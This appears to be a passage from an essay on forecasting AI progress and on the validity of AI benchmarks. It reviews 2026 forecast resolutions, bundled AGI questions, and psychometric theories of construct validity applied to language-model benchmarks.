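Forecasters can also act as their own judges. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts about what AI could do by the end of the year. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, and gave the easier tasks about an 80% chance and the harder ones about 20%. She scored the forecasts as of August 13 in a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026).

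| Task | Chance given in January | Cotra's verdict in August |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Achieved |
| Play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Achieved |
| Make a passable two-hour visual novel from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Probably achieved |
| Make a coherent four-minute video from a one-paragraph prompt | 80% | Close |
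| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
| Write a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish | 20% | Ambiguous, but achieved "in spirit" |
| Match a top player at the game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not yet |
| Make a short film that Cotra could not easily tell from a festival entry | 20% | Not yet |
| Make a long text game as good as one of her favorites | 20% | Clearly not |
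| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not |

The Olympiad question was easy to score because the Olympiad has official marks, and several systems got all 42 points. The wedding question was also easy to score, although "typical-complexity wedding" is a loose phrase, because Cotra was sure she would have heard about the first wedding that an AI planned from start to finish. Loose wording does little harm while systems are far below any reasonable standard, but it starts to matter when they get close.

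It was unclear whether an AI system could organize the birthday party. AI systems seemed to have every skill the job required, but Cotra could find no public record of one doing it. She consulted two AI models. Fable's answer was that it had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol's was that it probably had not. Cotra leaned toward Sol's answer, but added that an agent might manage the party if someone spent more on setting up the agent than a child's party is worth. The answer therefore depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and other effort used to bring out a model's best performance. In January, Planned Obsolescence had suggested a budget comparable to what a person would charge for the same task, but that does not settle how much work the human organizer may do first.

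The journal paper forecast was ambiguous because it combined two abilities, doing the mathematics and writing it up. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, with proofs checked by software. But several people told Cotra that agents could not explain the work well enough to write a paper by themselves. She had been thinking mostly of the mathematics when she made the forecast, so she counted it as achieved in spirit, but noted that it might still not be met on a strict reading by December. This is the reverse of a spurious resolution, because the systems had done what she meant but not what she wrote, and only she could report what she had meant.

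A forecast's wording can change over time. The August post describes the Slay the Spire forecast as matching a top player "who's been playing for 50 hours", but the January text gave no number of hours. The difference did not affect the verdict, because even with a harness built for the game, agents in one project had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher one.

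Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She did not automatically move up her forecasts for more extreme events, such as the automation of AI research. She explains in a footnote that she had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, "which also makes them disproportionately easier for AI systems."

That footnote applies well beyond these ten forecasts. Question writers look for tasks with clear outcomes because someone has to resolve the question. Developers look for such tasks too, because a model can learn from millions of attempts if a computer can grade them. An agent also works better when it can check its attempts and try again. So the tasks that make good forecast questions tend to be the ones on which AI improves fastest, even if no developer has seen the question.

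Software provides some evidence for this. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed about half the time on programming jobs that would take a person years, if the results are easy and cheap to check and the job needs few new ideas. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra points to agents that had written a web browser or a C compiler. These jobs would take people weeks or months, and their specifications are unusually complete. Her table also fits the pattern, since it lists the Olympiad's hardest problem as "decisively" solved and the birthday party as in doubt. But ten tasks are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

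If the effect is large, a long record of AI beating forecasts would overstate AI's progress on work that nobody knows how to specify. A large effect would also bias Ana's question, because easily rated one-liners will probably reach her standard before scripts reach Ben's.

### Questions that bundle several tests

A natural response is to require several tests at once. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, does this on Metaculus, the site where he had posted his question about AI humor. A single system has to pass several tests that, in the wording on Metaculus, a typical college-educated person could easily complete. They include a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, and a set of Winograd schemas. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asks for more. Manifold's *When will the first general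 AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site, gives four requirements:

1. The system passes a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and the participants can exchange text, images and audio.
2. Given suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent.
3. It answers at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a broad exam-style benchmark, and averages at least 90%.
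4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems on a programming benchmark at the first attempt.

The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the car. This requirement is meant to exclude four specialized programs joined together.

In December 2026, Metaculus gave an estimate of April 15, 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. The question cannot resolve until a system meets all four requirements, including the hardest. Someone who expects AI to pass the other three tests in 2027 and build the car in 2031 should answer 2031, even if they would call the 2027 system generally intelligent. That person's answer depends on when robots will have enough manual skill to build the car, but readers will probably take the Metaculus estimate as the date when forecasters expect AGI.

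The opposite error is also possible, since a system might meet all four requirements and still be unable to learn an ordinary job. The creator of Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* promised to resolve it based on whether the winning system seemed general enough to call AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that it would not seem general enough, though the market was tiny and used play money.

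The history of the estimate shows how hard a bundled question is to interpret. According to Metaculus, the estimate was April 2030 in February 2025 and October 2033 in October 2025, and it is now April 2030 again. Forecasters may have changed their minds about robots, Turing tests or AI in general, or different people may have been forecasting. Four separate questions would have shown which of these explains the changes.

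In December 2024, the median Metaculus forecast for Anthony's easier question was December 11, 2026. By late October 2025, it was October 17, 2027, so the forecast had moved about ten months later in roughly ten months. Progress may have disappointed forecasters, but they also had to guess whether anyone would stage the right kind of Turing test, because the Loebner Prize had ended in 2019.

Barnett's question can resolve without a demonstration, either through a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system could meet the requirements or through a majority vote of Barnett and two experts he chooses. This avoids waiting for someone to set up the model Ferrari test, but it also means that forecasters have to predict what a company will be willing to announce.

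### Wrong about the score, or wrong about the ability

A forecaster can misjudge how fast a score will rise or what the higher score will mean. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and its risks, made both mistakes about mathematics. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems with known answers, would be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

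That was an error about a score. Todd attributes such errors partly to being unsure whether a recent acceleration would last, and partly to not fully appreciating that, on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Todd made a separate error about the ability itself. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by December 2027. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had settled hundreds of other open problems. If Todd had known in 2025 that the FrontierMath score would reach 94%, he would have fully corrected his forecast of the score. But he might have raised the 7% only somewhat, because he expected the score to be weak evidence about original work.

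Predicting the ability without a benchmark is no more reliable. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem of this kind. The median answer was about 2054.

Litt, whose objections led to the softer proof task, made the opposite mistake about what a result would mean. In March 2025 he bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at three-to-one odds, that by 2030 AI would not be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Litt was to judge the quality. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reports that he conceded in August 2026, before the condition had been met, because he expected it to be met very soon. But he had imagined that a system able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them, and he now thought that was "definitely not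 true". He said the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

Litt spoke before the September and October results, so the sliver may have grown since. Still, counting both forecasts as "too slow" would hide that Todd underestimated how much a high score would mean, while Litt overestimated how much a single excellent paper would mean.

### What the remedies cost

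Numerical thresholds are the simplest remedy, and anyone can check them. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* quotes a bet of this kind, in which Barnett and Besiroglu offered even odds that no more than one of several events would happen by January 1, 2026. One event was a model scoring above 80% on every task in a broad exam benchmark. Another was a lab using more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or hardware worth $1 billion, to train one model. The training threshold still required some judgment, because the evidence for it was to be a "credible estimate". The main drawback of thresholds is that they may have little to do with the ability. They also favor tasks that are easy to specify, and so probably easier for AI.

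An expert panel can apply a loose word as people use it, and can reject a result that meets the written rules but not their intent. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's decisions as well as the technology. Marcus and Brundage did not name their judges, so a forecaster in 2025 had to guess how strict unknown people would be about screenplays. A single known judge is more predictable. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* counts a task as done when the result is good enough that its author would want to use it. That standard is sensible for the author's own job, but hard for anyone else to apply.

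Judges who also forecast have a conflict of interest. Litt lost money by his own verdict and Cotra published her doubts, but a question writer can't count on every judge to act that way. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a partial safeguard. The staff member who resolved the forecasting survey's questions also took part, but had promised to stay anonymous on the leaderboard.

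A resolution council is a standing panel that decides how many different forecast questions resolve. The AI Forecasting Dictionary offered any forecasting project the services of a council recruited from AI researchers. A council can build up a record of past verdicts, which makes its future ones easier to predict. It can also answer hypothetical questions, such as whether current methods could produce a superhuman player of the board game Othello that learned only by playing itself, if someone tried. But experts have to keep volunteering, perhaps for decades, to judge questions such as Anthony's about AI humor, which is open until 2050.

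Bundling several indicators makes a forecast less dependent on any one of them, but the question writer has to choose how many must be met. If all are required, the forecast date depends on the hardest one, as with the Ferrari. Requiring eight of ten avoids this, but gives a correct summary of a novel the same weight as a Nobel-caliber discovery. A grand title like "general AI" also makes people more likely to quote the date without the list of requirements behind it.

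Ana and Ben could write two questions and both forecast them. One would be about the ratings of the one-liners, and the other about whether at least two of three named television producers, reading scripts without knowing who wrote them, would want to film the system's script. Suppose Ana gives the system a 90% chance of getting good ratings and a 30% chance of winning over the producers. Ben can then see that she expects the system to do well on her test without being able to write a show, and they can argue about that before 2029.

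## What makes a test valid: three accounts

By 2029 Ana and Ben should know how raters judged the one-liners and how producers judged the script, but they may still disagree about how much either result shows about being funny. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what justifies treating a score as a measure of an attribute. Three of their accounts have been especially influential, and the same evidence can satisfy one but not another.

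An example shows how the three accounts differ. Suppose a model solves 90% of the 500 logic puzzles in a benchmark, and its developer therefore claims "this model can reason". Each puzzle gives clues, such as "the doctor is not next to the baker", and the solver has to use them to work out who sits where at a dinner.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what research psychologists should do before publishing a test. The answer was easy for some tests, such as a block puzzle used to pick workers, because the employer only needs to know whether high scorers turn out to be good workers. But a trait such as rigidity has no obvious outcome to check a test against. Two committee members, Cronbach and Meehl, addressed this problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Their example is a rigidity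 test checked against a psychiatrist's ratings. If the psychiatrist rated an easygoing patient as rigid largely because the patient had straightened a desk blotter, the ratings need validating as much as the test does.

Their alternative goes like this:

1. To say scientifically what something is, we have to state the laws in which it occurs.
2. These laws may connect constructs with observable results, constructs with other constructs, or observable results with each other. Together they form a nomological network (*nomos* is Greek for "law"). A law can be merely statistical, such as "anxious students usually sweat more when they fail".
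3. At least some of the laws must involve observable results, or no evidence could count against the construct.
4. If a test measures the construct, its scores will be related to other results in the ways the network predicts.

Validating a test therefore means checking those predictions. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, which suggests anxiety. If the test measured ambition, the scores should also correlate with students' career aims, but they hardly do.

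For the logic puzzles, a network might predict that a high-scoring model will also find contradictions in witness statements and do just as well when the dinner guests have unusual names. On this account, "this model can reason" means the model fits a whole pattern of such results, of which the 90% score is one small part.

Cronbach and Meehl also borrow a check for tests that people can practice. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test can still be a good measure of intellectual ability, but if coaching improves only the score, the test is a poor measure. The same check works for a model that developers have trained on logic puzzles.

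The result is usually a matter of degree, which we can sometimes put limits on. Two measures with a correlation of r share r² of their variance, the spread in their scores. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 0.40², or 16%, of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, then tentatively at least 36% does reflect creativity. The true share is then between 36% and 84%, a wide range that still rules out both a perfect test and a useless one.

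The main objection is that psychologists' networks are too weak to give a construct a definite meaning. Cronbach and Meehl partly concede this, writing that psychology works with "crude, half-explicit formulations" and that nobody will be able to say exactly what anxiety is until we know all the laws involving it. Borsboom, in the dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, prefers the term "nomological sketchwork", because the theories are vague enough to fit too many interpretations. For example, "people who have more of it do better at school and solve more puzzles" could describe reasoning, general knowledge or diligence.

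Psychologists have also done little to strengthen the networks. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers use them to quantify validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes dropping nomological networks and judging psychological theories by how well they explain things.

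Cronbach and Meehl reply that even a sketch of a network can support risky predictions. For example, professional actors and hunters who had carelessly shot someone both scored high on a personality scale built to identify psychopathic patients. A definition that covers both groups is hard to write, but clinicians who knew the scale would have predicted both results. Networks can also improve. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot. Later they found that thermometers gave more regular results than touch, and now they would trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

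### Messick and Kane's argument

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick complained that psychologists had divided validity into separate types that testers could substitute for one another. He wanted a single concept covering both what a score means and the social consequences of using it. In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he had called validity "a matter of degree, not all or none". The main professional standards for testing in the United States now take a similar view, defining validity as how far evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Shepard defends that definition in *Evaluating test validity* (2016).

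Kane turned this approach into a procedure in a 2013 paper. The tester writes down the argument that leads from the test taker's answers to a conclusion or decision, then checks whether each step is plausible. The argument has up to four steps. Suppose an insurance company reads about the logic puzzles and wants the model to decide which customers' claims to pay.

| Step | What the company infers | Evidence it needs |
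|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model's answers deserve a score of 90% | The answer key is correct, and the grader does not reject right answers because of their format |
| Generalization | The model would solve about 90% of other puzzles of this kind | Results on new puzzles, on repeated runs and with reworded instructions |
| Extrapolation | The model reasons well outside the benchmark | Results on other reasoning tasks, including real insurance files |
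| Decision | The company should let the model decide claims | A comparison of what happens to customers and costs with and without the model |

Some of this evidence is easy to get. If the 500 puzzles are a random sample of their kind, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or about 1.3 percentage points, so the model's success rate on all such puzzles is probably between 87% and 93%. But testing the model on a thousand more puzzles would add no evidence for extrapolation to insurance files, which are a different kind of task.

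The decision requires yet another kind of evidence. For example, some schools use a test to pick out children who should wait a year before starting kindergarten. They have to show that children with low scores do better after waiting than they would have done otherwise, not just that these children struggle in kindergarten. Similarly, a model could reason well about insurance and still be a bad choice for the job if customers had no way to appeal its mistakes. Governments make such decisions too. As *Measurement to Meaning* points out, the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and developers of the riskier models have more legal obligations.

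On Kane's account, an interpretation of a test score is valid if someone has stated it clearly and supported it with appropriate evidence. "This model can reason" fails the first requirement because the developer has not explained what the claim implies about tasks other than puzzles.

Critics object that this makes validity too broad to establish. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns: whether a score means what people think it means, and whether they should use it for a given purpose. If consequences count, an accurate test of reasoning might become less valid because an employer used it to choose whom to fire. Since a test always has more consequences to study, nobody could ever finish validating it.

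Kane has a good answer to the worry about never finishing. The tester has to defend only the claims in the argument, so someone who claims less needs less evidence. If the developer had claimed only that its model is good at seating puzzles, it could have stopped after generalization. Shepard replies to the other worry by treating interpretation and use as one idea. But it still seems useful to know whether the employer's test was inaccurate or the employer was cruel, and calling both problems a lack of validity makes them harder to tell apart.

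A more serious problem is that the account does not explain what reasoning is. The company can't check whether the model reasons well outside the benchmark without some idea of which tasks require reasoning. Kane accepts this, as Freiesleben notes, and thinks that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

### Borsboom's cause

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

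Correlations alone cannot establish that a test is valid. In a city with cold winters, day length correlates strongly with temperature, but it does not measure temperature, because a heat wave does not make the day longer. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to spend less time on how an attribute relates to other attributes, and to study the process by which it affects test scores.

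"This model can reason" is a valid reading of the puzzle scores only if reasoning ability is an attribute that models have, and differences in that ability produce the differences in scores. If one model beats another because its training data contained more of the puzzles, the benchmark has measured a difference in memory, even if the higher-scoring model is also better at reasoning.

The usual objection is that AI models may have no such attribute. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. One response is to look inside the models, as interpretability researchers do when they try to trace a model's behavior to its internal parts. They have identified some mechanisms, but mostly for narrow things such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben considers this evidence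 too fragmentary to show that anything as general as reasoning exists inside a model. He also rejects reserving words like "reasoning" for people, since such words help us describe and predict what models do.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because researchers can test causal claims without first finding reasoning inside the model. They can change one clue so that a different seating plan becomes correct, and see whether the model's answer changes. They can also rename all the guests, which should make no difference. The 2021 experiment on the Winograd challenge was a test of this kind. These experiments can show that a score depends on something other than reasoning, even if they cannot prove that reasoning is a single thing.

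A model may well have no single attribute that corresponds to "reasoning". It could solve seating puzzles with one procedure and spot bad arguments with another, unrelated one. Borsboom and colleagues would then have to say that no test measures the model's "reasoning", because no such attribute exists. That would be useful to know, because anyone who expected the puzzle score to predict how well the model spots bad arguments would be relying on a connection that doesn't exist.

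### Should AI borrow a human network?

In March 2026 Freiesleben argued that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits current research on language models best. It does not require anyone to show that reasoning exists inside a model, and unlike Kane's account it helps researchers work out what "reasoning" means. He also thinks AI researchers can build better nomological networks than psychologists have, because they can easily run dozens of benchmarks on the same model, while psychologists struggle to get the same people to sit dozens of tests.

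In his procedure, researchers specify a network before they build any benchmark. They then design tests for narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and combine the results into a weighted score for reasoning. Next they check whether reasoning scores across many models are related to other scores as the network predicts. If not, they have to change either the tests or the network.

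Freiesleben suggests taking the starting network from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used classification of human mental abilities. In his worked example, reasoning should correlate with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and should be independent of emotional intelligence. He concedes that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in an AI model. But psychologists have tested the human theory thoroughly, and using it keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to the ordinary one.

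That second reason is good if the aim is to avoid misleading people. If a model solves hard puzzles but lacks the abilities that usually accompany such skill in people, users should know. The human network is much less suitable for deciding whether a benchmark works, because its relations describe how people differ. A person who can keep more clues in mind will probably solve longer puzzles, but a model can consult the whole list of clues at every step, so memory may not limit it in the same way. Models also differ from each other in ways that people don't. If newer models are better at both logic and emotional intelligence because developers trained them on more data of every kind, the two scores will rise together. Under Freiesleben's network, that would count against the benchmarks, though there might be nothing wrong with them.

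The same problem affects what researchers should do when theory and data conflict. Some studies suggest that a model can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Cronbach and Meehl list three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the network is wrong, or the experiment was badly designed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are still learning how to design them.

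Cronbach and Meehl advise doubting the test if many varied results support the theory, and changing the theory if the evidence for the test is stronger. The human network has decades of evidence behind it as a theory of people but very little as a theory of AI models, so we should not assume it is right when a model's scores conflict with it. Researchers who respond to every such conflict by replacing the benchmark, until the scores look human, would never find out that the model's abilities have a different structure.

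Cronbach and Meehl require researchers to collect new data before relying on the result, whichever side they change. Otherwise the researchers may only have adjusted the theory to fit the first set of scores. Changing the network also changes what a word like "reasoning" means. If researchers drop the link between reasoning and working memory, they can still say that the model reasons, but they mean something slightly different by it.

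Freiesleben makes a good case for writing down a network, and a weaker one for trusting the human version. He accepts that a match between scores and network would not prove what Borsboom and colleagues want to prove. But he argues that any real causal structure should produce correlations, so a mismatch with the data counts against the network on either account. Experiments like renaming the dinner guests could supply some of the evidence that correlations cannot. Cronbach and Meehl's account allows such experiments, and they themselves recommended watching how people solve a test and comparing scores under different instructions.

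### Starting from the claim

Some claims about a model don't need a network. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen and colleagues set out a framework that starts with the claim someone wants to make and then works out what evidence it needs. That depends first on whether the claim is about a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, or about a construct. It also depends on whether the claim is about the same thing the tester measured and, if not, whether the score supports the claim directly or only by way of a construct.

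Their main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Developers have presented scores on it as evidence of "graduate-level reasoning". The same score could support several claims:

- **The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences.** The test measures this directly, so the main issues are whether the questions cover the subjects properly and whether the result holds in other settings. Experts wrote the questions, which helps, but they may have left out some topics.
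- **Models with higher scores will do better on PhD qualifying exams.** This needs evidence that GPQA scores predict exam results. If they do, nobody has to agree on what scientific reasoning is.
- **The model has general reasoning abilities that extend beyond current human specialties.** This is a claim about a construct, and it needs evidence that GPQA measures reasoning as a whole and little else.

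The framework is closer to Kane's account than to the others, but it shows more clearly how much validation work researchers can avoid by making a modest claim. A benchmark that does not measure reasoning may still predict exam results well, so researchers need not discard it.

For the claim about general reasoning, however, Salaudeen and colleagues return to Cronbach and Meehl. They call a nomological network vital for such claims and add that nobody had yet made an explicit one for AI. Freiesleben's proposal the following year offered one way to fill this gap, using a network originally developed for people. The developer with the logic puzzles can use the framework to identify what kind of evidence is missing, but it doesn't make that evidence any easier to find.

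### What a forecaster would have to add

Each account would ask Ana to add something to her comedy forecast.

Cronbach and Meehl would want Ana to list in advance what she expects from a funny system besides good ratings. She might predict that it can tell which of its jokes would be wrong for a wedding, and that its ratings won't depend on the length of the jokes. Ben has to accept much the same list. Cronbach and Meehl describe two researchers who study aggressiveness, one counting only open assaults and the other including repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test works will convince the other that it doesn't. If some of Ana's predictions fail, she may change her idea of what being funny involves, but she can't then count the same results as support for the new idea.

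Kane would have her write out each step of the argument from the ratings to the conclusion she wants to draw, and she could give each step a probability. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that the system matches the staff writers in the planned comparison. If it does, she gives an 80% chance that it would match them again with new jokes and new raters. If it matches them both times, she gives a 40% chance that producers would want to film its script. The chance that all three happen is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 29%.

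Borsboom and colleagues would ask what has to produce the ratings for the test to be valid. If Ana means the ability to invent jokes, the test could use prompts about events from the week of the test, so the system can't just repeat an old joke about them. She can put that rule in the question today. It is much harder to write rules in 2026 for examining the inner workings of a system nobody has built, so a forecaster who wanted to satisfy this account completely would probably have to leave much to expert judges.

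She would also need a plan in case "funny" turns out to cover more than one ability. If the system writes one-liners by one process and scripts by another, there may be no fact about how funny it is overall. Ana and Ben could still resolve their separate questions about the raters and the producers, but not the original forecast.

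## Whether a test covers the ability and nothing else

People who disagree about what validity is can still check a test for two faults. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Ana's test of one-liners has this fault if being funny includes writing scripts. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct causes differences in scores. The automated judge of joke writers had this fault, because its rankings depended almost entirely on the length of their jokes.

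Fixing one of these faults often causes the other. If Ana adds a half-hour script to her test, it will cover more of comedy writing, but some raters will get tired, and the scores will partly reflect how long they are willing to read.

Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. A model that has memorized an answer gains a point it would not otherwise have earned. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed ask for answers in a structured format, such as those programs use to exchange data. On these benchmarks, a model that solves the problem may still lose the point if it misplaces a bracket.

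One benchmark can have both faults. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of English-language tasks that researchers long treated as a general marker of progress. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) point out in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that its tasks neglect negation and pragmatics, which is what speakers imply beyond their literal words. GLUE also requires knowledge of the world, which its overall score mixes with command of English, so a model can lose points on a sentence whose grammar it handled perfectly. Requiring this knowledge is a fault if "language understanding" means command of English, but not if it means working out what somebody is telling you.

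### Can any benchmark stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues take their title from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that benchmarks of general ability make the same impossible claim:

1. A general ability, such as understanding language, covers an open-ended range of tasks and settings.
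2. A benchmark is a finite set of items that particular people collected from particular places.
3. Such a set could stand for the whole ability only if its makers had chosen the tasks systematically, for example from a theory of what the ability consists of.
4. The makers of the famous benchmarks mostly chose what was convenient.
5. So a high score shows skill at the included tasks, and adding more tasks would not change that.

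The evidence for the fourth step is good. GLUE's makers informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or awkward formats. ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, took its categories from a database of English words that linguists had built for another purpose. About 45% of its photographs came from the United States and only about 1% from China. Companies still made large claims based on such scores. In 2021, for example, Microsoft called beating people on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

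The argument doesn't show that the problem is a benchmark's finite number of tasks. Pollsters can learn about millions of voters from a thousand because they know who the voters are and can sample them at random. Nobody can list the tasks that make up language understanding, so researchers can't sample them that way. The objection wouldn't apply to a benchmark for a job with a known workload, such as sorting one company's customer emails. Raji and colleagues accept this, and want researchers to reserve benchmarks for concrete tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analyzing a system's errors or removing its components one at a time.

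Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, offers the best reply. Hardt agrees with all the standard criticisms of benchmarks but argues that they have driven real progress, because they rank models well even when the scores themselves mean little. The models that did best on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, were largely the ones that did best on ImageNet. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a noisy dataset built to differ from ImageNet in everything but size, the designs ranked in the same order. The accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

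This is a strong defense of benchmarks as a way to choose between designs. It doesn't support the claims that Raji and colleagues criticized, since the best of twenty models may still understand very little. It also creates a problem for forecasters, because many forecast questions are about when a model will pass some score, such as 90%, and by Hardt's account the score is what doesn't generalize. A question about which of two systems will do better would be more reliable, though fewer people would care about the answer.

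Rankings have also become less dependable. All the ImageNet models learned from the same data, whereas language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed collections. Modern benchmarks also combine many tasks into a single ranking, and Hardt warns that adding weak models can change which one comes first. Suppose a benchmark orders models by their average rank on three tasks. Model A narrowly beats model B on two tasks and loses badly on the third, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 against B's 1.67. Then the benchmark adds two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but beat A, though not B, on the third. A's ranks are now 1, 1 and 4, for an average of 2, while B still averages 1.67 and takes the lead, even though neither A nor B has changed.

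A high combined score may also be weak evidence of how well a model does real work. When Epoch AI, a research group, gave six models tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt's overall view is that benchmarks are broken but fixable.

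### What 29 reviewers found

Bean and colleagues investigated how common such faults are, starting with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and an AI model discarded those that were plainly off topic, leaving 522. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each one.

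| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Definition is contested (among those that have one) | 47.8% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Takes all its items from whatever data was readily available | 12.3% |
| Scores at least partly by exact match with a correct answer | 81.3% |
| Reports uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
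| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes articles that only suggested their design captured users' needs better than earlier ones. Items chosen for convenience can weaken a test in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark made of AIME problems therefore can't show how well models handle awkward numbers, which give them more trouble.

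The review's own reliability was moderate. Two experts independently read 46 of its articles, chosen at random, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If a question has k possible answers and the experts agree on a share P of the articles, kappa is (P − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k). For a yes-or-no question, 0.524 corresponds to agreement on 76% of articles. The figure for contested definitions is probably less trustworthy than the one for statistical tests, since it is easy to check whether an article has error bars.

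Bean and colleagues also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the ones forecasters quote most. Safety benchmarks may be no better. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found significant shortcomings in how they define and measure risk.

From their review, Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations, which they applied to GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems:

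1. Define the phenomenon. GSM8K's makers described both the task and the "informal reasoning" it was meant to probe. They noted that the problems require reading comprehension as well as logic, so someone should label how much of each a problem needs.
2. Measure only that phenomenon. A model may reason correctly and then slip in the arithmetic. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, but other testers may not. It would be safer to let every model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and have the scoring program work it out.
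3. Choose representative items. The problem writers started from varied examples, and other people checked the results. Adding reworded versions of the same problems would show whether a model depends on the phrasing.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data. GSM8K passes easily, because its makers wrote it from scratch.
5. Prepare for contamination. The makers should have kept some problems private and put a canary string in the public files. This is a unique sequence of characters that helps developers find the files and exclude them from training data.
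6. Use statistics. GSM8K has a large number of problems, and its makers reported the spread of results over several runs.
7. Analyze the errors. The makers did not, though other researchers later sorted the mistakes into types and used them to improve models.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity. The makers explained how GSM8K improved on older sets of math problems, but not how word problems relate to logical reasoning in general.

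Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school math, and that people should be more careful when they cite it as a test of logical reasoning.

### Memory, shortcuts and practice

A model can get an item right without the ability in several ways. It may recall the answer because the item was in its training data, which is called contamination. It may use a shortcut, a clue that gives away the answer, such as the word frequencies that the Winograd challenge was designed to rule out. It may also benefit from training toward the test, which means practicing on similar material, even if it has never seen an item.

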